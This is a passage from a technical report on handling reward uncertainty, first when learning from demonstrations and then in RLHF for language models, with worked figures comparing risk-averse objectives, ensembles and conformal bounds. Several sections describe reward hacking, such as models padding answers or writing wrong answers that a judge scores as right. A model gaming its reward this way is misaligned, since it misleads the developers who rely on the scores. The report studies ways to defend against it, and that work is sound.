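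Using several priors and reporting the worst bound guards against a poor choice among them, but they may all share the same features and model of choice. A more radical option is to drop the probabilities. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) study the set of all rewards under which the demonstrator's shortfall from the optimum lies within a stated range. Suppose a demonstrator takes the seven-tile detour instead of the shortcut, and red and white tiles both carry penalties, which sum to 1. Red must then be at least five times as bad as white if the demonstrator is perfect, but only at least three times as bad if the demonstrator may fall short by up to 0.5.

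This approach requires no β and no assumption about how errors are distributed, but the engineer has to state a limit on the demonstrator's errors. A bound over the whole set is also a worst case, and therefore loose. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can learn the complete set efficiently when there are very many states. They therefore classify individual rewards by how large the demonstrator's shortfall would be under each one.

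Held-out calibration tests the bounds on tasks whose true reward is known. The engineer assigns goals to people, collects demonstrations, computes the bounds, and counts how many hold. If only 80% of the 95% bounds hold, they need a wider margin. Withholding some of a user's own rankings takes less work, but it only tests how well the learned reward predicts rankings. The rewards that failed in Tien and colleagues' study did very well on that kind of test.

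Conformal methods turn such a test into a guarantee. The engineer takes 99 past tasks, subtracts the stated bound on regret from the true regret for each task, and sorts the differences. Adding the 95th smallest difference to the bound for a new task gives a bound that holds with a probability of at least 95%. The counting argument is the same as in step three, and it works even if the posterior is badly wrong, because a worse posterior leads to a larger correction. A 95% bound requires at least 19 past tasks.

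The guarantee requires the new task to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one. It also holds only on average over tasks, so if 5% of users have an unusual preference that the features can't represent, the bound may fail for all of them.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) certifies a policy without a posterior over rewards. The method samples tasks, runs the policy several times in each, and computes a lower bound on its average performance in each. From the number of tasks that meet a required level, it calculates how likely the next task is to meet it, allowing for the limited number of tasks and runs. At the confidence settings in the paper's experiments, if 250 sampled tasks all pass, the method certifies with 99% confidence that a new task will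 pass with a probability of about 94%. In the paper's tests, which included simulated walking robots, the certificates were correct and close to the policies' actual reliability.

To use this method for a robot that learns from demonstrations, an engineer would treat each user and their demonstrations as one task. Someone would then have to score the robot's behaviour by the user's true preferences, either by assigning the user's goals or by asking the user to judge the results. The certificate also assumes that future tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution as the tested ones. If none of the 250 test floors contained lava, the certificate provides no protection on a floor that does.

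## Using these tools on language models trained from preferences

Chatbot developers can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a final layer that turns its embedding e of the prompt and response into a score:

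**score = w · e(prompt, response)**

Training raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, using the Bradley-Terry formula from step one. The developer then trains the language model itself to write responses that score well while staying close to its starting version (the reference model):

**maximise (average score) − κ × (relative entropy between the new model and the reference model)**

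A larger κ keeps the model closer to the reference. If the embedding stays fixed, the reward is linear again, and the policy value is w · μ, where μ is the average embedding of the model's responses. The methods from the earlier steps therefore apply in principle.

Uncertainty about w matters because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those that people compared. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this using a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. As training continued, the smaller reward model's scores rose, while the larger model's scores peaked and then fell.

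### Three tails that papers call risk-averse

A language model chooses its responses partly at random, and the reward is uncertain too. Papers on "risk-averse" training therefore average over the worst 1 − α share of three different things:

- **Response tail:** fix one reward model and average over the policy's lowest-scoring responses.
- **Per-response caution:** for each response, average over the reward hypotheses that give it the lowest scores. Then average the results over all responses.
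- **Whole-policy caution:** average over all responses to get the policy value under each hypothesis. Then average over the hypotheses with the lowest values.

Only caution about the policy as a whole matches the CVaR term in the BROIL objective. The tail of the response distribution reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which here is randomness in the model's outputs under a reward that the developer treats as known.

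Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Response A scores 1 under the first and −1 under the second, and response B scores the reverse. With α = 0.5, the reward tail is whichever hypothesis is worse. For the response tail, the fixed reward is the average of the rewards under the two hypotheses.

| Policy | Response tail | Per-response caution | Whole-policy caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | −1 | −1 |
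| A or B with equal probability | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Both responses have an average score of 0, so the response tail shows no risk in either policy. Applying caution to each response separately gives both policies a score of −1, which leaves no reason to mix the responses. Applying caution to the policy as a whole favours the mixture, because it scores 0 under either hypothesis.

### Why per-response caution is never milder

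The adversary from step two, who reweights the hypotheses within a cap, explains the difference. Under whole-policy caution, it must choose one set of probabilities q for all responses. Under per-response caution, it can choose a new set for each response y:

**min over q of E_y[Σ qᵢrᵢ(y)] ≥ E_y[min over q of Σ qᵢrᵢ(y)]**

The left side is whole-policy caution, and the right side is per-response caution. For any q, each response's reweighted score is at least the lowest score the adversary could give that response. Averaging over responses preserves this inequality for every q, including the one that minimises the left side. The two sides are equal if the same q is worst for every response. The argument also works without the cap, so it covers the worst case over hypotheses.

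The size of the gap depends on whether the reward model makes the same mistake on many responses. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, the score of each has a standard deviation of 1 across hypotheses, and all the errors are jointly normal. At α = 0.95, the two kinds of caution reduce the average score by these amounts:

| Correlation between errors | Per-response caution | Whole-policy caution |
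|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 2.06 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 2.06 |

Whole-policy caution mostly ignores isolated errors, which average out, and penalises shared ones, such as overrating long answers. This is useful against reward hacking, because training tends to push many responses towards the same flaw. Per-response caution penalises both kinds of error equally. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) resembles per-response caution, because it defines the set of possible human preferences separately at each point and so lets its adversary choose the worst case at each one.

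However, a person who asks one medical question gets one answer. If that answer is harmful, opposite errors in other users' answers don't help them. The developer may therefore have good reason to prefer per-response caution, even though it lowers average answer quality.

### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, used the response tail to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. In each round, the model wrote a batch of continuations, a fixed classifier scored them, and the update used only those with the lowest scores. Training began with full batches, so that the model could learn from successes first, and then narrowed to a set share such as the worst 20% (α = 0.8 in this report's notation; the paper uses α for the share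 itself).

For the most negative film reviews, the average sentiment score was −2.61 before fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. Fluency fell slightly. The risk-averse version selects the tail from all prompts pooled together, so the tail is probably mostly continuations of hostile prompts. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra training on hard cases.

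In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the tail separately for each prompt. They train a single model that takes the tail level as an input, so a user can adjust the level later. The table gives the average safety score in each stated tail for Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, on a safety task. Higher scores are safer.

| Model | Worst 20% (α = 0.8) | Worst 80% (α = 0.2) |
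|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk level stated in the prompt only | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| A separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the separately trained ones. But the model trained only for the worst 10% does almost as well in both columns, so adjusting the level helps little on this task. The gap is larger for film reviews (0.79 against 0.90 in the worst 80%), though smaller than the variation between runs.

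Neither paper's training objective accounts for uncertainty about the scorer. If a toxicity classifier misses an insult, the insult gets a good score and stays out of the tail, no matter how high α is.

### Ensembles, last layers and quantiles

Being cautious about the reward requires a measure of its uncertainty, and the simplest way to get one is to train several reward models and compare their scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data, and the models' scores for one factual answer about who created Superman varied widely.

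In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last two rules, which are more cautious, reduced reward hacking. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions, also in 2023, but noted that ensemble members can share errors. They also found that taking the lowest score could do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble was small or its members were too similar. If annotators favour long answers, all the reward models trained on their choices are likely to overrate length, and a penalty on disagreement can't correct an error that every member shares.

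A Bayesian last layer, as in Bayesian REX, takes less computation because it treats only the final weights w as uncertain. If their posterior covariance is Σ and e is the vector of features a response feeds into that layer, the response's score has a standard deviation of √(eᵀΣe). Computing this takes one pass through the reward model and one matrix multiplication.

Zhang and colleagues use a related formula with M⁻¹ in place of Σ, where M is a matrix built from the embeddings of all the compared responses. On both of their data sets, the resulting uncertainty estimate rose with the gap between the smaller and larger reward models' scores. On the summarisation data, the disagreement among three smaller reward models didn't rise steadily with this gap, even when they used five models instead.

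However, M adds up the embeddings of individual responses, while a comparison gives information only about the difference between two embeddings. Suppose the two responses in each pair were equally formal, but some pairs were more formal than others. The comparisons would then provide no evidence about whether people like formality, yet M would indicate that the weight on formality was well known.

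*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward from sparse, non-negative factors to suppress misleading cues such as length. It fits the posterior by variational inference, which can make the posterior too narrow, as in the AVRIL example in step one.

Quantile reward models predict a range of ratings for each response instead of a single score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the median as the score and the width of the range as the uncertainty. With unlimited data, the range would approach the spread of ratings for that response, which reflects disagreement between raters, not epistemic uncertainty. Separate ranges also don't show which errors occur together, so they aren't enough to calculate CVaR or a high-confidence bound for a whole policy. Ensembles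 and last-layer posteriors can supply this information, because each ensemble member or posterior sample scores every response.

### One formula for three penalties

Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules from 2023 are limits or approximations of the entropic score from step two, applied to each response. The mean and the lowest score are its limits for very small and very large θ (the sensitivity to risk). The variance penalty, with a multiple of θ/2, is exact for normally distributed scores but can go badly wrong for others. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1, so the mean is 0.6:

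| θ | Entropic score | Mean minus θ/2 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 10 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

At θ = 10, the variance penalty gives a score far below the lowest score from any ensemble member, which is −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a few members are not enough to estimate the distribution's finer shape reliably.

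With five members, an ensemble's estimate of even the variance has a relative error of about 71%. The error for K members is √(2/(K − 1)), so ten members give 47%, and reducing it to 10% requires 201. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimate is off by more than half the true variance in 46% of cases. Optimisation makes this worse by favouring responses whose uncertainty the ensemble happens to underestimate.

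Hahami and colleagues also propose setting θ to 1/κ so that there is one less number to choose, though they note that the two don't have to be linked. But κ = 0.05 then gives θ = 20, and a response whose score has a standard deviation of 1 loses 10 points.

Their derivation also shows that a posterior doesn't by itself imply caution. They assume an adversary to derive the entropic score, which penalizes uncertain responses. If they instead treat "this response is optimal" as an uncertain event and average over the reward, uncertain responses get a bonus. The developer has to justify caution on other grounds, such as the risk of reward hacking.

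### Choosing among many candidate responses

In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses and a reward model picks one. A larger N raises the chance of finding a good response, but also of finding one that the reward model overrates.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract a penalty for unfamiliar responses. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, then use its prediction error on a new response as the penalty. The table shows the share of correct answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. "Peak" is the best result for any N, and "512" is the result for the largest N.

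| Selection by | School maths (GSM8K): peak, 512 | Harder maths (MATH-500): peak, 512 | Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard): peak, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The second network was trained only on school maths. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best, so using it made the results worse. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 responses was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

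The penalty acts on each response separately. It measures how unfamiliar the response is, which may or may not correspond to the reward model's error, and it isn't derived from a distribution over reward hypotheses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar signal during training, penalising responses whose compressed embeddings lie far from those of the reference model's responses.

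### Changing how strongly the model learns from a score

Other methods use uncertainty to change the size of the training update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a helpful short answer scores 8 and a padded one scores 20, which raises the group's average to 9. The algorithm then discourages the helpful answer and strongly encourages the padded one. Pan and colleagues reduce the influence of responses with wide uncertainty ranges, but this can't make the algorithm encourage a response it would otherwise discourage.

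*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) compares responses in pairs and gives less weight to pairs with wide ranges, which can change whether training encourages or discourages a response. In the paper's example, the best of three responses goes from slightly discouraged (−0.007) to slightly encouraged (+0.003), but a worse response with a wide range still gets the strongest encouragement (+0.08). On reasoning tests, the method's average accuracy was 5.2% higher in relative terms than the strongest competing method's, and 7.0% higher on unfamiliar tasks. The weights use the sum of the two ranges' widths, so they don't account for the possibility that an error shared by both responses cancels in the comparison.

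Banerjee and colleagues multiply the penalty for departing from the reference model by the variance of the score, which keeps the language model closer to the reference where the score is uncertain. They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary RLHF in each of seven settings, then measured how often a policy did worse than the reference model.

| Language model | Source of scores | Ordinary RLHF | Variance-aware |
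|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble of ten reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |

The risk also fell in the three other settings. Average rewards didn't differ significantly in any of the seven, so the method mainly made training results more consistent.

Only the GPT-2 experiment took the true reward from a separate, larger reward model. In the others, a language model gave each response a range of scores, and the true reward was the middle of that range. This made the training scores right on average, which excludes the systematic errors behind reward hacking. The penalty may also have been stronger in the new method than in ordinary RLHF. In the formulas as printed, ordinary RLHF gives the penalty a weight of 1, while the new method weights it by the variance,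 which is 33 for a range 20 points wide.

### The nearest relative of the BROIL objective

No published language-model experiment appears to maximise CVaR over a reward posterior for the whole policy. The closest is AdvPO, the training method of Zhang and colleagues. It searches a region around the fitted weights ŵ for the weights that make the policy look worst, then trains the policy against them. Apart from the usual penalty for leaving the reference model, the objective is

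**ŵ · g − b × √(gᵀM⁻¹g)**

Here g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of a set of acceptable responses, such as human-written summaries, and b sets the size of the region. Subtracting the second average serves the same purpose as subtracting the demonstrator's feature counts in BROIL.

The two objectives can coincide if the posterior over the weights is Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance M⁻¹. The formula from step two then gives a CVaR of ŵ · g − 2.06 × √(gᵀM⁻¹g) at α = 0.95, so AdvPO with b = 2.06 is the same as BROIL with λ = 0, and b = 1 corresponds to a λ of about 0.5. But Zhang and colleagues describe a region that contains all the true weights with high probability. For 4,096 weights and 95% probability, this would require a b of about 65 under the same posterior, which is far more cautious.

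Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less conservative than penalising each response for its own uncertainty. They also compared the two methods, with GPT-4 and people judging the responses. AdvPO won 67% of comparisons and lost 30% on summaries of Reddit posts, and won 36% and lost 24.5% on dialogues.

The acceptable responses may explain much of this, because only AdvPO used them. On the summaries, AdvPO also beat a version of itself without them, 74% to 17%. A fairer test of the effect of caution is the comparison with ordinary RLHF using the same acceptable responses, which AdvPO beat 55% to 39%.

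The full BROIL objective is computationally practical to try with a Bayesian last layer. Multiplying the average embedding of a batch of responses by, say, 10,000 sampled weight vectors, as in step three, would give the policy's value under each vector. With 4,096 weights per vector, this takes about 41 million multiplications, far less computation than generating the responses. The policy update would then use a single weighted average of the sampled rewards, as in PG-BROIL.

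Small batches would make training too cautious, though. With one response per batch, whole-policy caution becomes per-response caution, and other small batches fall in between. Averaging embeddings over recent batches would reduce this excess caution. Finding a posterior that covers the errors the policy will exploit is harder, because the last layer can't represent anything the embedding leaves out.

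### Coverage of the stated bounds

Most of these experiments test whether caution leads to better responses, not whether a stated bound is true. Yu and colleagues call their penalised score a lower confidence bound, but it has no confidence level to check. Zhang and colleagues show that their uncertainty estimate rises with the reward model's error, which is weaker evidence than showing that a 95% interval contains the right score 95% of the time.

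Banerjee and colleagues state a high-probability lower bound, but their main experiments don't include a count of how often it holds. The probability printed in the paper falls as the safety margin grows, but their proof implies that it should rise. According to the proof, 95% confidence requires a margin of about √(3n) standard deviations for n possible prompt-response pairs. For a million pairs, that is about 1,700 standard deviations, which makes the bound too loose to use.

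Pan and colleagues apply the conformal approach from the previous section to a set of rated responses to get a coverage guarantee. The guarantee requires new responses to be exchangeable with the rated ones, and training breaks this condition by changing how the model writes. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) relies on the same condition for its lower bounds on the scores of partial chains of reasoning.

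Lee and colleagues address the change by giving more weight to calibration examples of response types that have become more common. This works if every type appeared during calibration and keeps the same distribution of true rewards. Reward hacking can violate both conditions, for example if the model learns to write wrong answers that the judging model places in the same category as right ones.

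A valid conformal interval covers the reward of one response, and its coverage probability is an average over all responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a developer can still get a bound on the whole policy. When each lower limit holds with 95% probability, the average of the lower limits overstates the policy's value by at most 0.05 in expectation. Subtracting 0.05 from that average therefore gives a cautious estimate without a reward posterior, though it requires the same conditions on how responses may change as the intervals do.

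*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) bounds the trained model's behaviour more directly. The method uses one part of the data to choose a candidate model and the other part to compute an upper bound on that model's unsafe behaviour. If the bound is too high, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The same principle applies in step four, where a policy is re-scored on fresh samples. The bound accounts for error from the limited amount of test data, but not for error in the measure of what is unsafe.
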